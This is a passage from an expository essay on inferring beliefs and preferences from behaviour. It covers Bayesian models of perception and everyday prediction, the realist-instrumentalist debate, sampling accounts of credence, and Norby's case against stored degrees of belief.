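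By similar reasoning, reversing both parts of a sensible description barely lengthens it. If the woman hates getting wet and chooses well, there is an equally good description in which she loves getting wet and chooses as badly as possible. Likewise, in the two-box example, an agent with a credence of 0.6 that wants the reward and has b = 0.5 behaves exactly like one with the same credence that wants to avoid the reward and has b = −0.5. Changing the size of the rewards can't distinguish the two agents, because the minus signs always cancel.

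Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that a sensible description of a human being is more complex than the odd ones, so a preference for simplicity would count against it. They base this on the amount of detail that a full account of human bias would need. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for goods, apparently more for chocolate than for wine. An account of the buyers' real preferences would have to state the size of every such effect. The conjecture is less plausible for simple agents. A short program with goals and beliefs generated the simulated forager's behaviour, so the forager's true description may be about as simple as any other. If other descriptions are equally simple, a preference for simplicity still doesn't identify the forager's goals.

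This result about goals also matters for beliefs. Armstrong and Mindermann count false beliefs among the limitations that make people depart from rationality, so an agent's beliefs are part of its planner. An observer who can't identify the planner from behaviour therefore can't identify the beliefs. The woman whose planner ignores her goals needs no credence in rain, and resembles the robot that looks up its acts in a table.

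Their solution is to add what they call normative assumptions, about which goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. People must already share some of these, since they often agree about what others want and when others are being irrational. Lewis's principle of charity has a similar role. The experimental methods also depend on such assumptions. Houlsby and colleagues assumed that participants were trying to follow the instructions. The foraging study treated food as a benefit and pressing a button as a cost, and allowed the agent to be wrong only about particular numbers. Baker and colleagues assumed that the student wanted lunch and preferred a shorter walk. Given such assumptions, the data can determine much of the rest.

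A false assumption may distort the estimated belief. Suppose an agent has a credence of 0.5 that the reward is in the left box and a b of 0.5, but a habit of reaching left adds 1 to its log odds of choosing that box. It picks left 73.1 per cent of the time when the rewards are equal, and 37.8 per cent of the time when the reward is 4 on the left and 10 on the right. An experimenter who overlooks the habit and solves the two equations will find a credence of 0.625 and a b of 0.4, which fit both results perfectly.

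A third pair of rewards would expose this mistake. With 10 on the left and 4 on the right, the experimenter would expect the agent to pick left 87.0 per cent of the time, but it would do so 92.4 per cent of the time. A model that includes the habit fits all three results and gives the correct credence of 0.5. Experimenters can also model more complicated biases if they know which ones to look for. Owain Evans and colleagues, whose work Armstrong and Mindermann discuss, inferred agents' preferences together with particular biases, such as short-sighted planning.

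Testing more pairs of rewards would not expose the agent that wants to avoid the reward and always chooses badly. The experimenter might notice that the agent looks pleased when it finds the reward, but that helps only if he assumes agents look pleased when they get what they want.

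## What does the success of Bayesian models show about belief?

An experimenter who infers beliefs from behaviour has to assume that the agent learns and chooses in a roughly sensible way, so it matters how well this assumption fits real people. Over the past few decades, psychologists have built Bayesian models of how people see, move and guess, and some of these models predict behaviour closely. Philosophers disagree about whether this success is evidence that people have the credences that the models attribute to them.

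### Combining sight and touch

Someone who looks at a block while holding it has two sources of information about its height, and neither is exact. If she looked at the block many times, her visual estimates would scatter around the true height, and so would her estimates from touch. Suppose both sets of estimates follow bell curves, with standard deviations (a measure of scatter) of σᵥ for vision and σₜ for touch, and that she has no prior opinion about the height. By Bayes' rule, her best estimate is then a weighted average:

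estimate = wᵥ × seen height + wₜ × felt height

wᵥ = (1/σᵥ²) ÷ (1/σᵥ² + 1/σₜ²)

The weight for touch, wₜ, is 1 − wᵥ. The standard deviation of the combined estimate, σ, follows from

1/σ² = 1/σᵥ² + 1/σₜ²

If the standard deviations are 1 millimetre for vision and 2 for touch, the weights are 1 ÷ 1.25 = 0.8 for vision and 0.2 for touch. A block that looks 57 millimetres high and feels 52 should seem 56 millimetres high. The combined standard deviation is about 0.89 millimetres, which is lower than for vision alone, so touch improves the estimate even though it is less reliable.

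In 2002 Marc Ernst and Martin Banks published a well-known test of this formula. Four people judged the height of a virtual ridge, about 55 millimetres high on average, seen through stereo glasses and felt through devices that pushed back against a finger and thumb. They first used one sense at a time, so that Ernst and Banks could measure the smallest difference in height they could detect with each. For touch, this threshold was about 8.5 per cent of the ridge's height. For vision, it ranged from 4 per cent when the image was clear to 20 per cent when it was very noisy. Since the threshold is proportional to the standard deviation, the formula predicts a weight for vision of about 0.82 with the clear image and 0.15 with the noisiest one.

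The participants then saw and felt the ridge together. In some trials its seen and felt heights secretly differed by up to 6 millimetres. The height of the ordinary ridge that participants judged equally tall showed how much weight they gave to each sense. These weights and the precision of the combined judgements were close to the predictions at every level of noise.

This is strong evidence because the single-sense trials had already fixed the predictions. The participants also had little chance to learn the right weights by trial and error, since they received no feedback and the noise changed unpredictably between trials. But the experiment tests only how people combine two pieces of evidence. The formula assumes they have no prior opinion, so the result can't show that people have priors.

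### Learning what to expect

Körding and Wolpert, in *Bayesian integration in sensorimotor learning* (2004), gave people a prior by controlling what they experienced. Ten participants reached for a target without seeing their hand. A cursor represented the finger, but the computer shifted it sideways by a different amount on each trial. The shifts followed a bell curve with an average of 1 cm to the right and a standard deviation of 0.5 cm. Halfway through the movement, the cursor either flashed for a tenth of a second, as a sharp dot, a blurred cloud or a very blurred cloud, or didn't appear. Participants could correct for the shift during the rest of the movement.

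A Bayesian participant would again take a weighted average, this time of the shift she has just seen and the average shift she has learned to expect:

estimate = w × 1 cm + (1 − w) × seen shift

w = σₛ² ÷ (σₛ² + σₚ²)

Here σₛ is the standard deviation of her visual estimates and σₚ is that of the shifts, 0.5 centimetres. A blurrier cursor makes σₛ larger, so she should rely more on the learned average.

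The participants behaved this way. When no cursor appeared, they pointed 0.97 centimetres to the left of the target, almost exactly cancelling the average shift. When the cursor did appear, the average shift influenced them more as the blur increased. Körding and Wolpert estimated σₛ from the participants' errors, and putting their figures into the formula gives the following estimates for a trial with a true shift of 2 centimetres.

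| Cursor | Inferred σₛ (cm) | Weight on the learned average | Average estimate of a 2 cm shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharp | 0.36 | 0.34 | 1.66 cm |
| Blurred | 0.67 | 0.64 | 1.36 cm |
| Very blurred | 0.80 | 0.72 | 1.28 cm |

The experiment was also designed to rule out a simpler explanation, that participants learn by trial and error how far to correct for each cursor position, without estimating how reliable their vision is. Participants found out where the cursor had ended up only on trials with a sharp dot. If they had learned these corrections from those trials and applied them to the others, blur would not have changed the average correction.

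Six other people practised with shifts that clustered around two values, 4 centimetres apart. Their corrections followed the curved pattern that a two-peaked prior predicts, and the best-fitting model put the peaks 4.8 centimetres apart. This result is weaker evidence, because these participants saw the cursor's final position on every trial and the blur never varied, so they could have learned the corrections directly. However, Hewitson, Sowman and Kaplan (2018) replicated the main findings in a study of how the brain represents this kind of learning.

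### Guessing totals

Conscious guesses about everyday life are closer to what people ordinarily mean by belief. Griffiths and Tenenbaum (2006), in *Optimal Predictions in Everyday Cognition*, asked 350 undergraduates questions such as how much a film would earn in total if it had taken $40 million so far. Others were about lifespans, the lengths of poems and films, terms in Congress, baking times, pharaohs' reigns and time spent on hold. Each student made one prediction per topic, based on one of five possible figures.

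The Bayesian model takes its prior from real records and assumes that someone is equally likely to come across a film, a poem or a person at any point in its course. If t is the amount so far, the credence in a total of T is proportional to

prior(T) × 1/T

for any T that is at least t, and zero otherwise. The model's guess is the median, the value that the true total is equally likely to fall above or below.

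The best guess then depends on the shape of the prior. Lifespans follow a bell curve around 75, so the best guess is about 75 for a man of 18 and only a little over 96 for a man of 96. Most films earn little and a few earn a fortune. The prior for a film's total earnings T is roughly proportional to T⁻ᵍ for some number g. If the film has earned t so far, the credence that its total exceeds x is (t/x)ᵍ, which equals 1/2 when x is 2^(1/g) times t. For real films this multiple is about 1.5, so a film that has earned 40 million dollars so far should end up with about 60 million. For terms in Congress, the best guess is the time already served plus a fixed number of years.

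Griffiths and Tenenbaum found that the students' median guesses about films' earnings and running times, the lengths of poems, lifespans and terms in Congress were indistinguishable from the model's predictions, even though the model had not been adjusted to fit them. The guesses about baking times for cakes were also close. Students overestimated the pharaohs' reigns, so the researchers asked 35 others how long a typical reign lasted. The median answer was 30 years, which is far too long, but the model matched the original guesses well when it used a prior based on that answer. With that prior, it predicts that a reign will last about 12 more years, compared with about 6 under a prior based on the real records.

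The question about time on hold is different, because researchers disagree about how waiting times are distributed. Griffiths and Tenenbaum chose the prior that best fitted the students' guesses, so the fit for this question is not evidence that the students used Bayesian reasoning.

Another weakness is that the model fits the median of many people's guesses. Mozer, Pashler and Homaei (2008), in *Optimal Predictions in Everyday Cognition: The Wisdom of Individuals or Crowds?*, suggest that most of the accuracy may come from averaging across people, and that each person may use a simple heuristic. One student might think of two successful films and guess something between their totals, while another does the same with two different films. The class's guesses together could then reflect the real distribution of film earnings even if no student had an accurate credence function for them. Each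 student gave only one answer about films, so the results can't show how much any one of them knew.

### The case for taking the models literally

In *Bayesian Models of the Mind* (2024), the philosopher Michael Rescorla defends realism about the models that explain behaviour best. A realist thinks we have good reason to believe that such a model describes, at least approximately, states and processes in the mind, while an instrumentalist thinks it only predicts which inputs lead to which outputs. The dispute resembles the one between mentalists and behaviourists about utility, though an instrumentalist about Bayesian models can be a realist about other psychological states.

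Rescorla argues that the models' explanatory success is reason to think they are approximately true, as many philosophers argue about theories in physics. One of his examples is a model that Yair Weiss, Eero Simoncelli and Edward Adelson published in 2002. In this model, the visual system has a prior that favours slow movement, because most objects move slowly. When the image of a moving object has low contrast, the evidence about its speed is poor and the prior has more influence, so the object should seem to move more slowly than it does. People do see it that way, and the same prior explains several other illusions that had seemed unrelated.

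A similar prior explains errors in navigation. When people steer to a remembered spot in virtual reality, they often go too far. An older theory held that they add up their movements imperfectly, as if some of the distance leaked away. In 2018 Kaushik Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues proposed instead that people underestimate their speed because they expect to be moving slowly. This account, unlike the leak theory, correctly predicts that people will overshoot more when the scene gives them poorer information about their speed. It also correctly predicts that they will stop short of very distant targets, because they become so unsure of their position that stopping early is the better gamble.

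Rescorla's other main argument is that people's responses change when their surroundings do. In a study by Frederike Petzschner and Stefan Glasauer, participants travelled a distance in virtual reality and then tried to reproduce it. In some sessions the distances were mostly short, and in others mostly medium or long. Participants' estimates moved towards the average distance in each session, although they had no feedback after the first few practice trials. The realist explains this by saying that they learned a new prior in each session. Rescorla thinks that an instrumentalist can describe the change but has no principled reason to expect it.

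Ned Block replies that whatever allows a system to imitate the effects of a prior may also allow it to imitate a change of prior. He points to an experiment on pea plants with roots in two pots. Both pots had the same average nutrient level, but the level was constant in one and varied in the other. The plants grew more roots in the constant pot when nutrients were plentiful and more in the variable pot when they were scarce. An agent with a suitable utility function would do the same to maximise expected utility, yet a pea plant has no nervous system and presumably no credences.

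Rescorla accepts that plants have no credences, but he denies that the cases are alike. Nobody has produced a model with a specified prior that predicts root growth in detail, or shown that such a model would explain anything that plant physiology won't. He also accepts that a system could imitate Bayesian inference with a look-up table, or by learning from rewards. But he thinks we should take this possibility seriously only when someone turns it into a model that explains as much as the Bayesian one. Learning from rewards can't easily explain Petzschner and Glasauer's results, for instance, because the participants received hardly any.

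Those results are easier to explain without a prior than Rescorla suggests. Suppose a person's estimate is always 0.7 times the distance she senses plus 0.3 times the average of the distances she has recently travelled. In a session where the average is 10 metres, she will judge 14 metres to be 12.8. When the distances change, the average changes, and her estimates change with it, without feedback. To make these estimates, she has to remember recent distances, but she doesn't have to assign probabilities.

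This rule can't explain Körding and Wolpert's results, though, because its weights are fixed. To fit those results, the weights would have to depend on how blurred the cursor is, and participants would have to get them roughly right on trials where they never learned the outcome. Something in the participants must therefore register both the usual shift and the reliability of what they have just seen. This is good evidence for states that have many of the functions of credences, and better evidence than a shift towards the average alone.

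### The case for agnosticism

Matteo Colombo and Peggy Seriès argued for an instrumentalist reading of Bayesian models in 2012. Colombo, Elkin and Hartmann extend the case against realism in *Being Realist about Bayes, and the Predictive Processing Theory of Mind* (2018). They recommend agnosticism about whether successful Bayesian models are true, and name Rescorla among the philosophers who have taken realism too far.

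Colombo and colleagues object to a common argument that the mind uses Bayesian methods. According to this argument, our senses give us incomplete and noisy information, so we need a way of coping with uncertainty, and since Bayesian methods are a good way of doing this, the mind probably uses them. Colombo and colleagues reply that the conclusion doesn't follow, because there are other ways to represent uncertainty. In the theory of imprecise probability, for example, a person can have a range of credences instead of a single one. In Ellsberg's urn, where 60 of the 90 balls are black or yellow in unknown proportions, someone's credence in drawing a black ball might be the whole range from 0 to 2/3. Other theories use measures of how possible or how surprising something is, which don't follow the rules of probability.

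Colombo and colleagues argue that the Bayesian approach is no simpler, more unifying or more rational than these alternatives, and that the evidence doesn't clearly favour it. They suspect it is popular partly for practical reasons, since psychologists can borrow many Bayesian tools from statistics and machine learning.

The alternatives they discuss already exist as mathematical theories, so their argument doesn't rely on the bare possibility of a rival, which Rescorla compares to the possibility that subatomic particles don't exist and the world only behaves as if they did. But a general theory of uncertainty may not predict the weights people give to sight and touch, and Rescorla is entitled to ask for a model that does. Until someone provides one, the reaching and touch experiments favour the Bayesian models, though only for the tasks in question. Also, a state that registers an average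 and a level of reliability need not have every feature of a credence function.

### Models fitted after the fact

Critics have also questioned how much of the models' success is genuine. Matt Jones and Bradley Love argued in 2011 that many Bayesian models explain behaviour by rational principles alone and pay too little attention to psychological mechanisms. The following year, Jeffrey Bowers and Colin Davis called some Bayesian explanations "just-so stories", objecting that a modeller who can choose the prior, the likelihood (how probable the evidence is on each hypothesis) and the costs can make a Bayesian model fit almost any behaviour.

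The reaching experiment shows how a change in one part of a model can offset a change in another. The weight on the learned average depends only on the ratio of σₛ to σₚ, so a participant for whom both are 0.5 centimetres will make the same average corrections as one for whom both are 1 centimetre. Körding and Wolpert dealt with this by assuming that the participants had learned the true spread of the shifts, 0.5 centimetres, and calculating σₛ from that figure. They then used σₛ to work out each participant's prior, and the results resembled the true distribution of shifts. But if the corrections followed the formula, this method was bound to give a prior with a width of about 0.5 centimetres, so the match in width is not an independent test.

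Körding and Wolpert acknowledged that they had shown only a qualitative match with Bayesian inference, because they had no separate measure of visual uncertainty. Such a measure is hard to obtain, since people bring their own expectations to any task. Turnham, Braun and Wolpert (2011), in *Inferring Visuomotor Priors for Sensorimotor Learning*, later developed a way to estimate people's expectations about how the hand's seen position relates to its real one. Ernst and Banks avoided the problem by first measuring each sense on its own.

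Marcus and Davis (2013), in *How Robust Are Probabilistic Models of Higher-Level Cognition?*, make the objection in detail against the study of everyday predictions. In one question, students guessed how long a poem is if a friend's favourite line is, say, line 5. The model assumed that a favourite line is equally likely to come from anywhere in the poem, but a collection of favourite passages shows that people tend to choose the first or last line. A model that includes this tendency gives very different predictions. Marcus and Davis also point out that any sensible guess at the poem's total length will be at least as large as the line number, which makes the fit look closer than it is. When they plotted only the number of lines still to come, the model had some predictive value but clearly differed from the students' guesses.

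Marcus and Davis raise a similar problem about films, which earn most of their money early. *The Dark Knight* took 158 million dollars of its 533 million total in its first three days. A film that someone hears about on a random day has therefore probably earned most of what it ever will, and the students' guesses were too high. This criticism holds only if its own assumption about how people hear about a film's earnings is right, but that supports Marcus and Davis's general point. Without separate evidence of what the students assumed, one can't tell whether they reasoned well from those assumptions.

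Whether a model fits can also depend on its rule for how people choose. In Michael Frank and Noah Goodman's experiment on communication, a speaker might want to refer to an object that was the only circle in a group and one of two blue things. Their model fitted very well on the assumption that listeners expect such a speaker to say "circle" two-thirds of the time and "blue" one-third. Marcus and Davis note that under standard decision theory the speaker would always choose the more informative word, "circle", and that the model's success depended on assuming the two-to-one split instead.

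Many defenders of Bayesian models reply that they use the framework to generate hypotheses, not to show that people are optimal, and that any particular model can turn out to be false. They agree that a claim of optimality needs much tighter constraints. They describe good practice fairly, but they thereby concede that a model's fit to the data proves little by itself.

Critics complain that modellers assume priors without explaining where they come from. Rescorla answers that an incomplete theory can still explain. Newton didn't explain how objects got their masses, and Darwin didn't know how heredity worked. The comparison is persuasive when a single prior explains many results, as the expectation of slow movement does, but it doesn't support a prior that someone introduced to explain one result and never used again.

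Rescorla also argues that many apparent failures have a Bayesian explanation. When two objects weigh the same, the smaller one feels heavier, even though one would expect larger objects to weigh more. A Bayesian model can explain this if the perceptual system estimates the objects' density. If people see a random number before they estimate a distance, their estimates move towards it. One model explains this by supposing that people start from that number, adjust it step by step and stop when further thought is no longer worth the effort. It also predicts that the bias should be greater under time pressure, and it is. Explanations of this kind are vulnerable to Bowers and Davis's objection until they predict something new, as the random-number model does.

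### Changing one part of a model

In 2009 Laurence Maloney and Pascal Mamassian proposed a way to test the parts of a Bayesian model separately. If someone really combines a prior, evidence and a loss function, an experimenter should be able to change one of them and predict the new behaviour using the other two. Someone who has only learned which response suits each situation would have to learn new responses after the change.

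An experimenter could distinguish the two people who each lose 1.5 on average by going without an umbrella. The first has a credence of 0.3 in rain and loses 5 by getting wet, while the second has a credence of 0.75 and loses 2. If the experimenter adds a penalty for getting wet that is worth 2 to both of them, the average loss from going without an umbrella becomes 0.3 × 7 = 2.1 for the first person and 0.75 × 4 = 3 for the second. If carrying an umbrella means a loss of 2.5 for each of them, only the second will take one. The test depends on knowing what the penalty is worth to each of them when it rains, so it can't remove the problem of state-dependent utility.

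Rescorla cites an experiment by Joseph Nashed, Frédéric Crevecoeur and Stephen Scott in which changing the costs had the predicted effect. People reached quickly for either a small circle or a wide rectangle, and on some trials a force pushed their arm sideways, far enough to make them miss the circle but not the rectangle. A system that weighs the cost of missing against the effort of correcting should correct only when reaching for the circle, and this is what people did. The blurred trials in the other reaching experiment are a similar success, but there the quality of the evidence changed instead of the costs.

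The test can also count against a model. Peter Battaglia, Jessica Hamrick and Joshua Tenenbaum showed people pictures of towers of blocks and asked whether they would fall. In their model, people understand Newtonian physics correctly and make mistakes because they slightly misperceive where the blocks are. It predicted the answers well. Marcus and Davis applied it to a different task with the same physics, judging which way a balance beam will tip. With any reasonable amount of perceptual error, the model predicted that people would always be right. But children and many adults often go wrong, for example by counting the weights and ignoring their distance from the centre.

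This failure counts against the broader claim that people have accurate physical beliefs and make mistakes only because they see imperfectly. It doesn't show that the model is wrong about towers, since people may use different methods for the two tasks. Marcus and Davis suspect that there are many such failures, and that researchers more often report the tasks on which Bayesian models succeed than those on which they fail.

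### Signs of priors in the brain

Rescorla observes that neuroscientists who study how the brain carries out Bayesian inference assume that it does so, but their assumption doesn't show that they are right. Recordings of brain activity can provide more direct evidence if an experimenter can decode from them the same prior that explains an animal's choices.

In 2025 the International Brain Laboratory, a collaboration of neuroscience groups, published such a study of 139 mice under the title *Brain-wide representations of prior information in mouse decision-making*. A striped patch appeared on the left or right of a screen, and the mouse turned a wheel to report which side it was on. For a stretch of trials the patch appeared on one side 80 per cent of the time, then the other side became the likelier one without warning. Even when the patch was too faint to see, the mice did better than chance,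 so they must have been using what they had learned about which side was likelier.

The researchers estimated each mouse's changing expectation from its behaviour and then tried to decode it from its brain activity. They succeeded in at least 20 to 30 per cent of brain regions, including early visual areas and areas that control movement. The expectation inferred from behaviour therefore corresponded to something physical inside the animal, which is more than an instrumentalist needs to suppose.

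However, in the model that best explained their behaviour, the mice based their expectations on a weighted average of their own recent choices, rather than using the ideal method of applying Bayes' rule to where the patch had appeared. The study therefore supports the existence of a state like a prior more strongly than it supports Bayesian updating. Decoding also can't show by itself that the brain uses the information, because activity in a region might vary with the expectation without affecting the mouse's choice. To find out, researchers would need to alter the activity and see whether the choices change as the model predicts.

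### Perception and personal belief

Even if a realist is right about the models of perception and movement, the credences in those models may not belong to the person. Rescorla describes perceptual inference as subpersonal: it happens in a system within the person, outside her awareness and control. He is willing to call the states involved credences, since he follows psychologists in leaving the term undefined. Jackson, by contrast, treats a credence as much the same as a person's confidence, and suggests that psychologists study it by asking people how confident they are.

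The visual system's expectations can affect how things look to a person without affecting what she believes. A driver in fog, for example, may see the road going by more slowly than it is because the contrast is poor. She can read her true speed from the dashboard and be nearly certain of it, and the road will still seem slow.

The difference also matters for Körding and Wolpert's participants. When questioned afterwards, they all said they had been unaware of any shift in the cursor. If offered a bet during the experiment that the cursor was about a centimetre to the right of their finger, they would probably have refused all but very generous odds. Their credence in a shift would have been low as measured by such bets, but their reaching movements fitted a confident expectation of one. An observer who treated every successful Bayesian model as a guide to what people believe would have to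 ascribe both credences to the same person.

Rescorla argues that people's mistakes on probability questions are poor evidence against Bayesian inference in perception, just as failing a logic course is poor evidence that a student can't reason deductively. By the same reasoning, accurate perception is poor evidence that a person's considered opinions are coherent. The study of everyday predictions bears more directly on those opinions, because the students were asked what they thought. But it combined many people's answers and relied on doubtful assumptions about what they took for granted, so it is much weaker evidence about any one student's credences than the experiments on sight and touch are about perception.

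## Can an agent have credences without storing a credence function?

If people have credences, they can't store them all one by one. Suppose someone has opinions on thirty logically independent yes-or-no questions, such as whether it will rain tomorrow and whether the trains will run. There are 2³⁰ possible combinations of answers, and a full credence function assigns a credence to each. Because these credences add up to 1, the last follows from the others, which leaves 2³⁰ − 1 numbers to store, or just over a billion. Sixty questions would require more than a billion times as many, and most people have opinions on far more than sixty questions.

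An agent can store far fewer numbers and still have all the same credences if each question depends directly on only a few others. Suppose the thirty questions are ordered so that the credence in each depends directly on the answers to at most three earlier ones. For example, whether the market opens might depend on rain, wind and whether it is a holiday. Three yes-or-no answers combine in eight ways, so the market question needs eight numbers, and all thirty questions need at most 30 × 8 = 240. Computer scientists call this arrangement a Bayesian network. Multiplying thirty of the network's credences, one for each answer, gives the credence in any complete set of answers, so the 240 numbers determine all of the billion.

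An agent could therefore match a credence function in at least three ways:

- It could store the function itself, with an entry for every combination.
- It could store something that generates the function, such as a network.
- It could merely be disposed to act in line with the function, for example out of habit, with nothing inside it that generates credences.

An observer can look for a generator by checking how a person's credences change after a single piece of news. Suppose the market gets a roof. Someone with a network changes the eight numbers for the market, and every credence that involves the market changes with them. Someone with a full list or a set of habits would have to change each of those credences separately, as the programmers of the look-up robot would. If many of a person's judgements adjust sensibly at once, she probably has something like a network.

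The size problem has worried philosophers who think beliefs are stored mental representations. Eric Schwitzgebel objected in 2002 that if they admit degrees of belief, they may need a representation for every possible proposition. In *How can representationalism accommodate degrees of belief?*, Rowbottom (2021) replies that someone who suspends judgement about a proposition already represents it, and a degree of belief only adds detail to that attitude. Conditional credences are harder to accommodate, because unlimited kinds of evidence might bear on whether it will rain. Rowbottom treats them as dispositions. To have a credence of 0.9 in rain given a falling barometer is to be disposed to become 0.9 confident of rain on learning that the barometer is falling, which requires no stored thought about barometers. Similarly, a person who has never thought about half of 888,888,888,888 is disposed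 to believe that it is 444,444,444,444. This answers Schwitzgebel's objection but doesn't explain how a finite mind comes to have so many suitable dispositions, which a generator would explain.

### Credence as a tendency to imagine

A network stores credences in little memory, but calculating a particular credence from it can be slow. The obvious way to find the credence that the market will open is to add up the credences of the more than 500 million combinations in which it does. Other methods shorten the sum for many networks, but no known method is fast for all of them.

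An agent can avoid the sum by sampling. It goes through the questions in order and answers each one at random, using the probabilities the network gives in light of the answers so far. The result is one imagined day. If the market opens on 70 of 100 imagined days, the agent's credence that it will open is about 0.7. In *The Bayesian Sampler*, Zhu, Sanborn and Chater (2020) give the example of someone at a village fair who wonders whether she could knock a coconut off its stand. She can recall past throws or imagine new ones, and count how many succeed. Sanborn and Chater (2016) had already argued that the brain approximates Bayesian inference in this way, without representing probabilities.

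The philosopher Thomas Icard proposed in the same year that a credence is a propensity to sample. On his view, a woman has a credence of 0.7 in rain if her internal model of the weather tends to produce rain 70 per cent of the times she consults it. Her mind need not explicitly represent the number 0.7, just as a bag of 70 red and 30 blue marbles need not contain a label giving the proportions. The propensity is still a real feature of how her mind works, so a mentalist can accept it.

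Sampling also explains why people's choices vary. If people learn that one of two responses is correct 70 per cent of the time, they would do best to choose it every time, but many choose it on only about 70 per cent of trials. An agent that takes one sample and acts on it would do the same. An agent that takes five samples and follows the majority picks the better response about 84 per cent of the time. Experimenters find that people choose the better response more often when the rewards are larger, and Zhu and colleagues suggest that this is because people then take more samples.

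In 2014 Edward Vul and colleagues argued that very few samples can be enough when thinking takes time. Suppose a right answer wins a point, a wrong one loses a point, each answer takes two seconds to give, and each sample adds one second.

| Samples per answer | Picks the likelier response | Answers correctly | Points per minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 58% | 3.2 |
| 5 | 84% | 63% | 2.3 |

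The extra samples improve accuracy by about 5 points but more than double the time per answer, so the agent earns more by acting on a single sample.

An experimenter who assumed the softmax rule would badly misread such an agent. Suppose its credence that the reward is in the left box is 0.7, and it samples a location according to its credences and opens that box. It opens the left box 70 per cent of the time, whether the reward is worth 10 in either box or 4 in the left and 10 in the right. Solving the softmax equations for these two results gives a credence of 0 in the left box and a negative b. The experimenter would conclude that the agent is certain the reward is on the right and tends to choose the worse option.

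Some evidence suggests that a single person's guesses behave like samples. In 2008 Vul and Harold Pashler asked people general-knowledge questions, such as what percentage of the world's airports are in the United States, then asked them again. The average of a person's two guesses was more accurate than either guess alone, and the benefit was larger when the guesses were three weeks apart. The first guess therefore left out some of what the person knew. Sampling would explain this, but people might also have remembered different facts the second time and reasoned from those.

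### Different processes behind the same report

An agent that samples has to turn its count into a report. The simplest way is to report the proportion, but with few samples this gives extreme answers. Someone who recalls only one throw at a coconut, a hit, would be certain of hitting it next time. Jacob Bernoulli calculated that it would take more than 25,000 samples to be almost sure that an estimate was within 0.02 of the true proportion.

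In the Bayesian sampler, the model that Zhu and colleagues propose, people moderate the proportion by a general prior about how probabilities tend to be distributed. If the event occurs in k of N samples, the report is

(k + β) ÷ (N + 2β)

where β measures the strength of the prior. With β = 1, one hit in one throw gives a report of 2/3 instead of 1. For someone with a credence of 0.9 who takes eight samples, the average count is 7.2, so the average report is (7.2 + 1) ÷ 10 = 0.82.

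A different process gives the same figure. Costello and Watts (2012), in *Surprisingly Rational*, suppose that a person looks through her memories and counts those in which the event happened, but misreads each memory with a small probability d. If the true proportion is P, she correctly counts a share P × (1 − d) and wrongly counts a share (1 − P) × d, so her average report is

P + d − 2dP

With P = 0.9 and d = 0.1, this is also 0.82. A person who read out a stored credence of 0.82 would give the same report. The elicited belief (the probability a person states when asked) can therefore differ from the credence behind it, and correcting for the difference depends on which process produced the report.

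Both models explain why people's reports tend to avoid 0 and 1. They also explain why, in two experiments by Costello and Watts, people's reports came very close to satisfying certain equations of probability theory even though the individual reports were biased. In one such equation, the credence in rain plus the credence in wind equals the credence in both plus the credence in at least one. Suppose a person's underlying credences are 0.6 in rain, 0.5 in wind, 0.4 in both and 0.7 in at least one. With d = 0.1, her average reports are 0.58, 0.50, 0.42 and 0.66. Three of the four differ from her credences, but rain and wind add up to 1.08, and so do the other two.

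They argue that this is hard to explain if people use rules of thumb, since the errors would have to cancel by luck. The argument is good evidence for some underlying process that respects the addition rule, but weaker evidence for noise in memory, because any process that moves every report the same fraction of the way towards 0.5 would produce the same cancellation. The Bayesian sampler is one such process. When β ÷ (N + 2β) equals d, the two models give the same average reports for simple events and for combinations with "and" or "or".

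Conditional probabilities can distinguish the Bayesian sampler from the noise model. The woman whose prior in rain is 0.1 should have a credence of 0.5 in rain given dark clouds. In the Bayesian sampler, she imagines only mornings with dark clouds and counts the wet ones, so her average report is 0.5. In a later extension of the noise model, she first picks out the memories she reads as cloudy, then counts those she also reads as wet. Because dark clouds are uncommon, many of the memories she picks out are of clear, dry mornings that she has misread as cloudy. With d = 0.1 and many memories, her average report falls to about 0.37.

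The models also differ in how much reports scatter. In the noise model, the scatter is the same at every credence, whereas in the Bayesian sampler it is greatest at 0.5. With eight samples and β = 1, the sampler's reports have a standard deviation of 0.14 at a credence of 0.5 and 0.08 at 0.9, and always lie between 0.1 and 0.9. In two experiments by Zhu and colleagues, the Bayesian sampler predicted people's average conditional judgements better than the noise model did, but which model better fitted the distribution of individual people's answers depended on how many samples the researchers assumed. Support from other data is also limited. *Clarifying the relationship between coherence and accuracy in probability judgments* uses the Bayesian sampler to explain why people with more coherent judgements are also more accurate, but claims only that the model is sufficient to produce this pattern,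 so another model might also produce it.

### Norby's case against stored degrees of belief

Both models assume that a stable proportion lies behind a person's varying reports. The philosopher Aaron Norby, in *Uncertainty without all the doubt*, denies that people have stable degrees of belief. He argues against what he calls the storage hypothesis, that degrees of belief are lasting attitudes from which an observer can predict a person's judgements and decisions. He intends the hypothesis to include the weaker claim that people merely behave as if they stored such attitudes. His argument therefore also applies to accounts that replace a stored list of degrees of belief with a network or a disposition.

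One of his examples is a man called Lot, who has bought a lottery ticket and can't afford a new car unless he wins. If someone mentions the ticket, Lot says he very probably won't be able to buy a car. When he plans how he will get to work next year, he doesn't think about the ticket, and he treats it as certain that he won't have a new car. He has no new evidence and hasn't changed his mind.

Some philosophers would say that Lot has both a steady high credence and an outright belief that he won't have a car. *How Do Beliefs Simplify Reasoning?* describes a popular account on which outright beliefs let people disregard small chances of error and so consider fewer possibilities. Norby objects that this names the phenomenon without explaining why people sometimes ignore their uncertainty.

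He and Phillips tested how thoroughly people ignore it. Their participants learned that 90 per cent of the objects with a certain feature, such as cartoon robots of one type, belonged to one category and 10 per cent to another. They then saw ten such objects in turn and could win a small prize by correctly judging whether all ten belonged to the common category. The chance of this was 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35, so the better answer was no, but a significant majority said yes. People who had to consider all ten objects together were more likely to say that at least one belonged to the other category, so the mistake was not just poor arithmetic. Participants who saw the objects in turn seem to have settled on the likelier category for each one and then ignored the chance that they were wrong.

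The cases of Lot and the robots involve small probabilities that people drop altogether. Norby's other evidence concerns how a question describes an event. Researchers might ask some people how likely a student, Colleen, thinks she is to go to college, and others how likely she thinks she is to go to the state university, the agricultural college or some other college. Both questions describe the same event, but experiments of this kind often find higher estimates for the second. Separate estimates for the three possibilities add up to even more. Unusual examples can have the opposite effect. People may think that someone is less likely to buy "a strawberry slicer, an oyster knife or some other utensil" than to buy "a kitchen utensil".

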